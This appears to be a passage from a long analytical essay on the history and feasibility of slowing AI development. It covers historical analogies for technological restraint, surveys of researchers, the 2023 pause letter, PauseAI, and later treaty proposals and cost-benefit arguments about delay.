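Grace's most striking medical example was the vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. This is broadly correct. In a small trial in the 1960s, three vaccinated children developed definite or probable rheumatic fever, the disease the vaccine was meant to prevent. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A material in a class of bacterial vaccines, and it did not revoke the rule until 2005. The ban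 was not quite total, since American researchers had started a small trial of a newer vaccine a few years earlier.

One regulator, acting on three cases of illness, helped to hold back an important vaccine against strep A for about 25 years. But most people who die from strep A live in poor countries, and drug companies had little money to gain by fighting the rule, whereas AI companies have a great deal to gain by fighting restrictions on AI.

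Heninger cited the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments as a restriction that never fully ended. It is closer to what Grace had in mind for AI, because the researchers organised it themselves before any accident. That July, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, their colleagues complied. The halt lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference. Within a few years the American government began to relax the guidelines that replaced it, because the feared accidents had not happened. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

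Berg and his colleagues asked a fairly small group of academics, many of whom depended on the same public funders, to wait a few months. The biotechnology industry barely existed. By 2022 private companies did most of the leading work in AI, and they would have lost customers and investors by pausing. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop voluntarily when they share a worry, though they stopped before much money was at stake.

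### Cloning, embryo editing and nuclear power

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, and there is no binding worldwide treaty. Editing the genes of embryos that will become children has met similar resistance. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

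Grace gave particular weight to the case of human genetic enhancement because so many countries had adopted the same policy without explicitly agreeing on it, even though she thought enhancement would make them more competitive. Some of her readers objected to the restraint. One wrote that rules against human enhancement were stifling a lot of progress, and another that the world had banned some tremendously valuable research without investing in ways to do it safely. Both complaints assume that the restrictions were effective, which supports Grace's view that restraint is feasible.

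However, a country that allowed genetic enhancement would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up, whereas an AI company can profit from a better model within weeks. The cases also differ in how much harm one rule-breaker can do. He Jiankui's experiments produced three gene-edited children, and the restrictions stayed in place. If a single developer built a misaligned AGI, punishing the developer afterwards would not undo the harm.

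Nuclear power shows that restraint can slow a technology that already has powerful customers. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at around 17% in the 1990s and has since fallen to about 9%. Public fear and tighter safety rules contributed, especially after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, as did high interest rates and weak growth in demand. The slowdown has lasted for decades but has never been worldwide. France built reactors quickly through the 1980s, and China is building them now.

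One of Grace's readers thought nuclear power was a strange example to find encouraging, because governments had obstructed its peaceful use but done comparatively little to obstruct the bomb. If governments treated AI the same way, the world would lose many of AI's benefits and still get military systems that plan against human adversaries, which are among the most likely to be dangerous.

Grace counted nuclear non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination. The same reader noted that five states had the bomb before the treaty, that about four more had acquired it since, and that the arms race produced thousands of weapons. This has been good enough so far because the world can survive nuclear weapons existing as long as nobody uses many of them. If the first nuclear explosion had set fire to the atmosphere, the same record would have been a complete failure. Most of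 these examples are encouraging for someone who only wants several more years for alignment research, but anyone who expects the first misaligned AGI to be fatal needs stricter restraint than any of them achieved.

### Coordination without a treaty

Grace thought people pictured coordination as one large agreement that every country is constantly tempted to break. She pointed to several simpler ways that large numbers of people end up behaving alike.

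Grace argued that people can coordinate without a treaty. Sometimes sharing information is enough, as when people avoid eating sand because they know it is bad for them. If AGI would probably kill whoever built it, she argued, spreading good information could achieve much of what a treaty would. Fear of disapproval can also restrain people. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would now be odd. Norms about acceptable speech can persist even if few people agree with the reasons for them, since those who fail to support a norm may be shamed as well. Governments with similar interests may also write similar laws, and Grace expected any rational government to worry about losing power to machines whose goals nobody could check.

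Stigma is the least familiar of these policies. One LessWrong user recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that it would help if people found capabilities research, or research that makes viruses more dangerous, deeply embarrassing. As the user remembered it, Yudkowsky answered that human psychology does not work that way. The user later came to disagree. Genetically engineering people could easily have become a glamorous field, and it seems that recent culture, more than human nature, kept that from happening.

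These mechanisms all reduce the number of people who do something, but a few people still do it. Suppose that 100 developers could each build a dangerous system, and that each independently has a 99% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one would probably go ahead. If each had a 99.9% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse would be about 90%. With only five capable developers, a 99% chance each would be enough to make it about 95%.

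Stigma and shared information are much more promising while few organisations can build the most advanced systems. They can also help keep that number low, because a developer that most researchers, investors and chip suppliers avoid will progress more slowly. But they cannot stop a developer that is rich, convinced that its system is safe and indifferent to disapproval. Stopping one would require someone with the power to enforce a rule.

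Miles Brundage, commenting on Grace's proposal, thought that companies could meanwhile show more restraint without giving up much. For example, they could release systems in safer ways and agree with one another on better practices. He thought the main shortage at the time was of good ideas and people to carry them out, more than of willingness to trade speed for safety. On this account modest restraint looks easy, but it would not have delayed AGI much.

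### What AI researchers believed

Grace's best evidence that people could be persuaded was that many AI researchers already seemed persuaded. In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts sent a survey to about 4,270 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 17% of them (738 people) answered at least some of the questions.

The survey asked respondents to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, such as human extinction. The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Two random groups of roughly 150 respondents each answered more specific questions. The median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 10% for this happening because people could not control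 AI.

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the result shows how unsteady such estimates are. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply, and 83% of those asked did not.

Some critics reject estimates of this kind altogether. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that respondents gave forecasts without supporting evidence, and that most doom scenarios depend on a chain of assumptions, such as an AI escaping control and then deciding to destroy humanity. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepted that evidence of an extinction risk may come too late to be useful, but argued that governments still have to set priorities and that these forecasts are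 far too unreliable to help.

These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger. They matter less here because Grace wanted to find out whether experts could take the danger seriously. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% for poor reasons may still be willing to discuss precautions.

But being willing to discuss precautions is far from supporting a slowdown. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, 70% of researchers agreed that AI with badly chosen goals was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% put it among the most important problems in their field. The next large survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents in autumn 2023 and a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent again gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave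 at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

That survey also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About a third preferred slower progress, and slightly more preferred faster progress. Researchers had become no less worried in the year after ChatGPT's release, but they disagreed about whether slower progress would be better.

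### Conversations with strangers

As informal evidence, Grace added that she could not remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers. A make-up artist had lectured her at length on the dangers of advanced AI, and a driver in Santiago had enthusiastically agreed with her about them. She suspected that the most stubborn sceptics were intellectuals close to the AI safety community, especially on Twitter. Many other people probably assumed that modern AI systems were programmed line by line, and she thought they might worry more if they learned that training produces systems even their makers do not understand.

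Grace described pleasant conversations with people who had nothing to lose by agreeing, and she did not claim that any of them had changed their vote or their job. Jeroen_W, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of her essay, reported that friends and family thought he was crazy whenever he explained the subject, though he said he might be bad at explaining it.

She also guessed that it might not take persuading so many people. She thought that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies that the danger was very serious would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

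### Carl Shulman's objection

The most thorough reply on feasibility came from Carl Shulman, who had worked on AI risk for many years and had co-written the 2013 model of AI races. He agreed that much would become possible if most scientists and officials believed that the risk of catastrophe was high. Governments could then spend tens of billions of dollars on understanding how AI systems work, as they already subsidise chip factories, and the best AI researchers would apply in large numbers to do safety research. But in his experience officials and researchers, including most of those who had answered the survey, found the danger too speculative to outweigh the benefits of rapid progress. In the same survey, researchers considered good outcomes much more likely than bad ones.

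More than 60 million people die each year, and he noted that safe and advanced AI could prevent almost all of these deaths. If so, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the eight billion people alive. Someone who cares only about people alive today should then accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If they put that risk at 5%, the delay would have to remove more than a seventh of it. Someone who agrees with the survey's median could therefore sincerely want AI to arrive quickly. Counting future generations makes delay look far better, but few governments give them that much weight.

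Shulman thought that the public worried about AI, but only weakly. People cared much more about climate change and nuclear war, yet the world kept producing fossil fuels and maintaining its nuclear arsenals. He recalled that President Obama, near the end of his term, had asked his scientific advisers about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and had concluded that it did not describe an immediate threat. Obama's public remarks were consistent with that conclusion. According to MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), when *Wired* asked him about the book in an interview, he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away".

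Shulman added that AI companies were putting almost none of their resources into safety, so it made little sense to expect them to give up highly profitable work. Even at the most safety-minded companies, he thought, the most powerful people seemed very keen to be ahead. It would be much easier to persuade companies to fund research that might demonstrate a danger, or to open their models to outside testing. Campaigners who pretended to have more support than they did would misjudge what to attempt. He wanted to prioritise evidence that could convince sceptics, since it would help with every possible response, including giving up the technology.

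Shulman was equally doubtful about allying with movements against other harms of AI. One commenter had suggested working with campaigners for privacy and fair algorithms, who already opposed ever larger models. Shulman replied that people who considered an AI takeover nonsense would ask for privacy rules and have no reason to ask for a limit on the number of chips used to train a model. Such a limit would be an enormous demand for the sake of privacy, and officials would not see how it addressed the complaint.

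The historical cases partly support him. The strep A rule followed illness in vaccinated children, and the most serious resistance to nuclear power followed nuclear accidents. But scientists halted the recombinant DNA experiments because of a hypothetical danger, and most countries rejected human cloning before anyone had tried it. Waiting for evidence is also clearly risky when the evidence has to come from increasingly dangerous systems.

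### The replies from Habryka and Critch

Oliver Habryka thought Shulman was overstating the opposition. He believed that nobody really knew what officials and voters wanted from AI, and that their attitudes were changing too fast for past behaviour to be a good guide. From chats with Uber drivers and time spent on Twitter and Reddit, which he acknowledged was weak evidence, he got the impression that a substantial part of the public was already afraid, either because change was happening too quickly or because they really expected killer robots.

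Another reader pointed out that governments had held back genetically modified crops even though the public had probably never felt as strongly about them as about the climate. One plausible explanation from the discussion was that the entire economy depends on fossil fuels, so replacing them is slow and expensive, whereas a government can obstruct a new technology before many people depend on it. By that reasoning, AI was easier to restrain in 2022 than it would be later, and more than a billion people now use it.

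Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had left MIRI for academia around 2017, had been telling the community for years that ordinary people could easily understand the argument that AI is dangerous because things smarter than us can outsmart us and cause us trouble. He felt that LessWrong had received this badly, and that even suggesting that outsiders might be worth coordinating with was fraught. Several people disputed this, and one replied that the entire field of AI governance rested on the idea of coordinating with outsiders.

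John Wentworth asked Critch why governments should be expected to stop dangerous AI when they had not even banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The risk was obvious, few powerful interests defended the work, and the world had just been through a pandemic, yet governments were still funding it. Nobody in the thread fully answered the question, though one reader replied that the United States had by then imposed drastic controls on AI chips, and so was evidently treating AI as a different kind of problem.

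The chip controls show that governments were prepared to take costly action over AI, but rivalry with China was the reason for them, so they are weak evidence on Wentworth's worry. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous gain-of-function experiments. That was quick compared with the strep A rule but very slow compared with the pace of AI development.

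In a longer reply to Critch, one writer accepted that people find the basic argument easy to follow, but doubted that agreeing with it would lead them to act sensibly. The writer argued that many people can also be persuaded that aliens visit the Earth, and that people convinced AI will be powerful often grasp its importance more readily than its danger. The writer gave the example of the researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Bostrom had once asked Hinton why he kept working on AI despite expecting governments to misuse it, and Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

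### How expert and official opinion moved

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Later that month he was listed first among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Grace had hoped that convincing ten company leaders of the danger would be enough for a decent slowdown. Several of the most important leaders had now publicly agreed that the danger was a very big deal, but their companies did not slow down. Her guess seems to have been wrong, unless she meant a much deeper conviction than signing a statement requires.

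Governments took longer to convince and lost interest sooner. They discussed AI safety at international summits in 2023 and 2024. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes policymakers as inclined to dismiss the risk of extinction as overblown and speculative, and reports that they turned away from the subject at the 2025 summit in Paris. The article approved of this for the time being but expected protective measures to become necessary as AI approached human intelligence. This is close to the attitude Shulman described two years earlier.

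### What the public wanted

Public opinion moved much further. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. In April 2023, days after the open letter calling for a pause, a YouGov poll shared on LessWrong found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development and 46% were concerned about extinction from AI.

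Shulman had warned about polls like this one. He wanted pollsters to present the counterarguments too, because majority support for an expensive programme often disappears once people hear that it would raise their taxes. YouGov had told people that more than a thousand technology leaders supported the pause before asking for their view. Rethink Priorities, a research group, ran its own poll that month. One of its staff had offered to run a proper survey in the same discussion where Shulman gave his warning. The poll found 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against, a smaller majority than YouGov's but still two to one.

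It is less clear how much people feared extinction in particular. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) concluded from forecasts and opinion polls that people saw a greater risk of catastrophe from AGI than from other threats to human survival, and that their worry about it had grown faster over the previous year. But when Rethink Priorities asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, and far more chose nuclear war or climate change. Shulman's comparison with the climate therefore still looked right in 2023 for extinction, the danger the community cared about most.

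Public unease about AI has lasted. AP-NORC titled its October 2026 poll of American adults *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A complaint about speed is closer to the 2022 proposals than general unease is, but it does not show what people would give up for slower progress.

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local ballot measures to restrict the building of data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the data centres almost every time, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026). These votes are better evidence of commitment than a poll, because towns that turn away a data centre also give up tax revenue and construction jobs.

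But the opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. These are complaints about having a data centre nearby, and a company can answer them by building elsewhere or paying for its own power. The ballot measures would slow AI only if so many places refused data centres that companies ran short of computing power. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) found little sign that AI decided votes that autumn, except on the ballot measures and in some local races.

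Grace had expected broad dislike of a technology to slow it, whatever people's reasons, and the data centre votes are the closest test of her view so far. Some people who wanted to slow AI were uneasy about relying on allies who opposed it for other reasons. A LessWrong user who had read a draft of her essay later called it one of the most important posts of 2022, but complained that most of the arguments then gaining support, about jobs, copyright and disinformation, would count equally against many harmless technologies. The user thought an alliance with the people making these arguments was probably still a good idea, but found it hard to ally with people without starting to confuse their beliefs with one's own.

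## From the 2022 proposals to the pause calls of 2023 and later

In spring 2023, proposals to halt AI development reached people who had never heard of LessWrong. Between late March and the end of May, an open letter called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite one in a national magazine, a Dutch software executive founded a protest group, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction. The 2022 essays came first, but that alone doesn't show they helped cause any of these events.

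### The calls of spring 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures.

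The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) followed on 31 March and explained how the threshold might work. According to the institute, most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could cover every run above a set amount. Such a pause would affect only a handful of developers and leave other AI research and existing products alone. The institute conceded that the regulation it wanted would take much longer than six months, but hoped a pause would help create the political will for it.

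The institute also thought that the companies would like to pause but felt pressure from their competitors, as in Grace's third game, where each player would hold back if it could count on the other. It answered the objection that rivals would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. Epoch AI later estimated China's average lag at seven months, only a month longer than the proposed pause. The objection matters less if the pause includes every key developer, as the letter demanded.

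Yudkowsky thought six months was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, published in TIME on 29 March, he wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted governments to indefinitely stop all large training runs worldwide, including those by armies, and to shut down the large clusters of processors used for training. Governments would track every processor sold and impose a falling cap on the computing power used in training, as Borlaug also came to propose.

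If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, Yudkowsky wanted other countries to be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. lc had compared the AI safety community with Israel but had borrowed only the nonviolent part of Israel's policy. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum now pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

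Some readers thought Yudkowsky was only being frank about what enforcing a treaty means. Others noticed that he would also use force against countries that had never signed it. One commenter granted that a person who put the chance of doom above 99% should accept a much greater risk of nuclear war, but called the plan "absolutely insane" for anyone who, like the commenter, put that chance below 20%. Supporting Yudkowsky's plan therefore requires far more pessimism than supporting lc's did, because talking to a researcher does very little harm if the pessimism turns out to be wrong.

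Two months later the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. According to the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader of Meta had signed. The statement called for making the risk a global priority but did not ask anyone to pause, so a company could sign it and keep training larger models. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted the world to put as much effort into reducing the risk as it had put into avoiding nuclear war.

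According to the *About Us* page of the protest group PauseAI, Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, after putting his job on hold. *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, a Politico report by Volpicelli (2023), described the group's protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office that month. Five people came, and one held a placard objecting to a 10% risk of extinction. The group had about 140 members on its chat server. It wanted companies to stop releasing ever more powerful systems and all governments to sign a treaty on AI.

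### How the demands differed from those of 2022

| Text | Whom it addresses | What is to stop | For how long | What ends the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lc, April 2022 | People who could approach AGI researchers | Work at the leading AGI laboratories | As long as possible | Nothing specified |
| Borlaug, July 2022 | Lobbyists and campaigners | Deployment of new models without a committee's approval | No limit | Approval of each model |
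| Larsen and colleagues, November 2022 | Alignment researchers and community-builders | Some publication, and the release of models that fail safety tests | Varies | Passing the tests |
| Grace, December 2022 | The AI safety community | AI progress in general, or its most dangerous kinds | Varies | Strong confidence in safety, for the dangerous kinds |
| Open letter, March 2023 | AI laboratories, then governments | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Agreement on safety protocols, if they are ready |
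| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Governments and the public | All large training runs | Indefinitely, perhaps for decades | A solution to the safety of superhuman AI |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | The whole world | Nothing | – | – |
| PauseAI, from 2023 | Governments | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Indefinitely | Knowledge of how to build them safely, under democratic control |

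The biggest change from 2022 to 2023 was the audience. In 2022, advocates of slowing AI were arguing with their own community about how its members should spend their time, and nobody outside it had reason to reply. The campaigners of 2023 made demands of companies and governments, which could agree or refuse in public.

The 2023 letter and the later campaigns also had a narrower focus, on training runs above a certain size. Much of what Grace and Larsen proposed in 2022 would have slowed AI a little in many places, through job choices, publishing habits and attitudes at companies. The closest 2022 precedent for limiting training runs is Beth Barnes's plan, in which a developer would not train a larger model until its alignment had reached a set level. But Barnes wanted to measure how dangerous a model was, whereas the letter used GPT-4 as its limit because GPT-4 was the strongest system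 available.

Grace had accepted that halting a category of AI until it was safe might rule out some systems for good. In its detailed proposal, PauseAI (2024) likewise concluded that nobody should ever train such systems if alignment turns out to be unsolvable. By then it defined "more powerful than GPT-4" as having more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), taking more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or being likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The proposal would require an international agency to approve large training runs and releases.

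Two of PauseAI's secondary measures have clear precedents in 2022. PauseAI wanted limits on publishing more efficient training methods, which lc and Larsen had hoped to achieve by persuasion. It also wanted to ban training on copyrighted material, partly because this would slow progress towards superintelligence. Borlaug had also proposed slowing AI through rules about other harms. Readers accused Borlaug of dishonesty, but their complaints do not apply to PauseAI, which stated both of its reasons openly.

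### Whether the 2022 essays influenced the letter

No document directly links the 2022 essays to the letter. The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign. Neither the letter nor the institute's answers to questions mention lc, Borlaug, Larsen or Grace.

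The letter cites several works from 2022, but they are about why AI might be dangerous, not about slowing it. It quotes OpenAI on the idea of limits. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced projects might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might have to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signatories wrote that this point had come.

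A footnote lists technologies that society has held back, including human cloning and editing genes that people pass on to their children. Grace had used similar examples, but they are obvious ones that anyone making the argument might have picked.

Grace was certainly in contact with Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, who had both helped to found the Future of Life Institute. They were among the 28 people she thanked for discussion or encouragement, so at least two people at the institute probably knew of her ideas three months before the letter. But they did not necessarily agree with her, since she also thanked Rohin Shah, who was sceptical of slowing AI. Aguirre and Tallinn may also have influenced Grace, or all three may have reached similar views separately.

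Grace discussed the letter on Hear This Idea in 2023, where one of the hosts said that her essay had "preempted" it. She had signed the letter. She thought that someone writing such a letter might worry that it would attract little attention and make a pause look hopeless. But the letter already existed when she had to decide whether to sign it, so the only question was whether she wanted it to have more support.

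The best evidence of influence concerns the AI safety community itself. LessWrong, which invites users to review old posts, lists two reviews of lc's post and three of Grace's essay. One reviewer of Grace's essay found its influence hard to judge but guessed that it had been very influential. This reviewer and many others had changed their strategies around the time it came out, and slowing AI had become a much more common goal. Another reviewer thought the essay had been quite influential. These reviewers know how their own circle changed, but ChatGPT, released three weeks before the essay, could have caused some of that change.

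The open letter and Yudkowsky's article seem to have started more discussion than Grace's essay had, even on the community's own website. The list of posts under the site's *Slowing Down AI* tag is incomplete, but it includes six others that appeared within five days of Grace's essay, five of which scored six points or fewer. Only one appeared between New Year and the letter, and nine followed between 30 March and 17 April.

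The influence of the new AI models is much better documented. The letter names GPT-4 in its central demand and cites OpenAI's technical report on it. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter used OpenAI's own account of GPT-4's risks to argue that no single company could find and prevent all the harms of such models. OpenAI released GPT-4 only in mid-March, so the letter could hardly have taken this form earlier.

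PauseAI's history is similar. Volpicelli reported that Meindertsma first became preoccupied with AI risk when he heard a talk by Nick Bostrom, and started organising after the release of ChatGPT. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the group took its name from the open letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder. Meindertsma told Politico that most members had a background in AI safety or worked in technology. Neither report mentions any of the 2022 essays, though some members may well have read them.

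Yudkowsky gave a different reason for his hope. Friends had told him that people outside the industry often respond to the risk of extinction by suggesting that nobody build AGI, and he found this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in 20 years. Grace and Andrew Critch had both said that outsiders grasp the danger easily. Yudkowsky did not name the friends, so it is unclear whether Grace was one of them. Her organization, AI Impacts, was based at MIRI, where he worked, though she described it as fairly separate.

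The 2022 essays probably made the AI safety community more willing to support a pause, but they probably had little or no influence on the decision to call for one. The letter would probably have appeared without them, because GPT-4 alarmed many people who had never read them. But some people who signed it, joined PauseAI or funded later campaigns might have hesitated if the community had still regarded slowing AI as futile.

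### After the letter failed

None of the leading AI companies paused. Grace had expected that they might not. She told Hear This Idea that even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it drew a lot of attention.

The criticism she took most seriously was that a six-month pause would shrink the leading company's lead, making the race tighter afterwards and causing little delay overall. She agreed that if the only options were six months and nothing, it might be better to let one company stay ahead and hope it would pause near the end. But she thought both outcomes were bad, and that a short pause would make a long one more likely because people would have learned that a pause was possible and practised carrying one out.

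Grace also thought an early pause would be easier, because nobody yet knew exactly who would profit from the next systems, whereas later particular people would expect to make a fortune within a year. One of the hosts worried that people would stop listening if campaigners raised the alarm and nothing terrible happened for several years. Grace compared public trust to a stake in a bet, which grows if the bet succeeds. She expected AI to keep looking frightening, so she thought campaigners would probably win that bet.

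Some later events fit her prediction. PauseAI took its name from the letter, and a later statement by the same institute gathered four times as many signatures. But by then, as she had feared, the companies had also grown richer and released much stronger systems, so the next attempt met with more resistance as well as more support.

PauseAI stayed small. In 2026, da Rui and Fournes reported in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the group had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had a presence in more than 15 countries. Its largest protest, which they believed was the largest ever held about AI safety, drew 300 people in London. They were asking for money because PauseAI's funds would run out in October.

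Da Rui and Fournes's explanation for the lack of a pause is relevant to Grace's hope that persuading ten company leaders might be enough. They described a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but wanted more public support before she could act. In their view, politicians often accept the argument for a pause but do nothing, because no voters demand one and industry lobbies against it. PauseAI therefore tries to build a group of voters that politicians can see and count. Da Rui and Fournes also said that the belief that a pause is impossible is self-fulfilling.

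In 2022, Grace suspected that some members of the community avoided the subject of slowing AI because they associated it with terrorism. That danger became real in April 2026, when a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. Goldman reported that he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, none explicitly calling for violence, according to the group. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had never been a member.

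Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, blamed constant talk of imminent extinction and named Yudkowsky as an example. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want a pause with people who use violence. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had earlier expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protests. They founded a separate group, Stop AI, which later removed both.

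### Treaties and a ban on superintelligence

After MIRI turned to public communication and policy, its staff worked out what a worldwide halt would involve. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on MIRI research, Scher (2025) proposed an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He used arms control treaties as models and acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless projects from dangerous ones.

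The proposal follows from Yudkowsky's argument in 2022 that anything short of a complete worldwide halt would only postpone disaster. He then wanted somebody to use an aligned AGI to stop everyone else, whereas MIRI now asks governments to impose the halt. MIRI still expects much less from partial restraint than Grace did.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute lists 134,015 signatures. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would last until these conditions were met, so it would not expire before anyone was ready. Grace had counted a conditional halt of this kind as one way of slowing AI. The 2022 proposals did not make public support a separate condition, but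 Grace did argue that researchers had no moral right to endanger everyone else, and requiring public support is one way to act on that argument.

The statement leaves open what counts as superintelligence and who would enforce the ban. A company could sincerely support it and keep building stronger systems until someone decided that the next one would be superintelligent. One of Grace's critics raised this problem in 2022, pointing out that nobody knows which small improvement will be the fatal one.

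### Carlsmith on restraint in practice

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, one of the most careful recent essays on the subject. The essay documents the influence of the 2022 debate. Carlsmith cites Grace's essay for the game theory of arms races and thanks her and Thomas Larsen for discussions.

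He asks opponents of restraint to imagine a realistic case in which humanity will survive only if it slows AI down. He writes that anyone who admits such cases exist and still rejects restraint is planning to die in them. He therefore wants governments and companies to prepare the means to slow down, even if they do not need them yet, which he calls "building the brakes".

In his version of the race, two countries face three possible outcomes. If your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival does, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When the rival is certain to rush, your country does better by rushing too, since this lowers the risk and gives you a better result if everyone survives. When the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk.

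Whether rushing is worth the risk depends on how much better victory is than sharing. If extinction is worth 0 and a world led by your own country is worth 1, rushing against a patient rival is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world, so it is better whenever that value is above about 0.56. One objection to Grace's games is that they left out the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith's example includes them, because the countries that hold back still build superintelligence later and enjoy its benefits.

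Carlsmith then asks how long a delay should last. Like Shulman, he counts the people who would die during the delay, and he adds a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe from other causes. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers could easily make this much progress in each of the first few years, though perhaps they could not keep up that pace for decades.

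In a 2026 analysis, Bostrom considered only people alive today and found that they would benefit from a delay of at most a few years. This holds even if the risk starts at 99%, because the benefit of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. The result counts against lc's argument that the most pessimistic people should work hardest for delay, since in Bostrom's analysis a high present risk is no reason to wait if nobody is reducing it. lc's argument still holds for people who consider a good outcome practically impossible, because they have nothing to lose by waiting.

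For the same reason, Carlsmith criticises campaigners who would keep a halt in place until there is a formal proof of safety or near-universal agreement. People would still face other dangers during the halt, and these might eventually outweigh the remaining danger from AI. His criticism could apply to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, depending on how broad a scientific agreement its supporters would require.

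He would rather have rules that apply again at each new level of capability than a single long pause. Developers would have to meet a standard before going further, and a neutral body would certify that they had, as regulators already do for aircraft and nuclear power stations. This develops Barnes's 2022 plan by putting into law a decision she had left to the companies.

Carlsmith is more optimistic about such rules within one country than between countries. He takes the China objection seriously, worries about backlash and overhang, and fears that an international system strong enough to stop AI development would put too much power in too few hands. But he thinks people give up on agreement too quickly, since political will could grow a great deal as AI changes more people's lives. He points to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people, as an example of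 what countries can do when they consider a threat serious enough.

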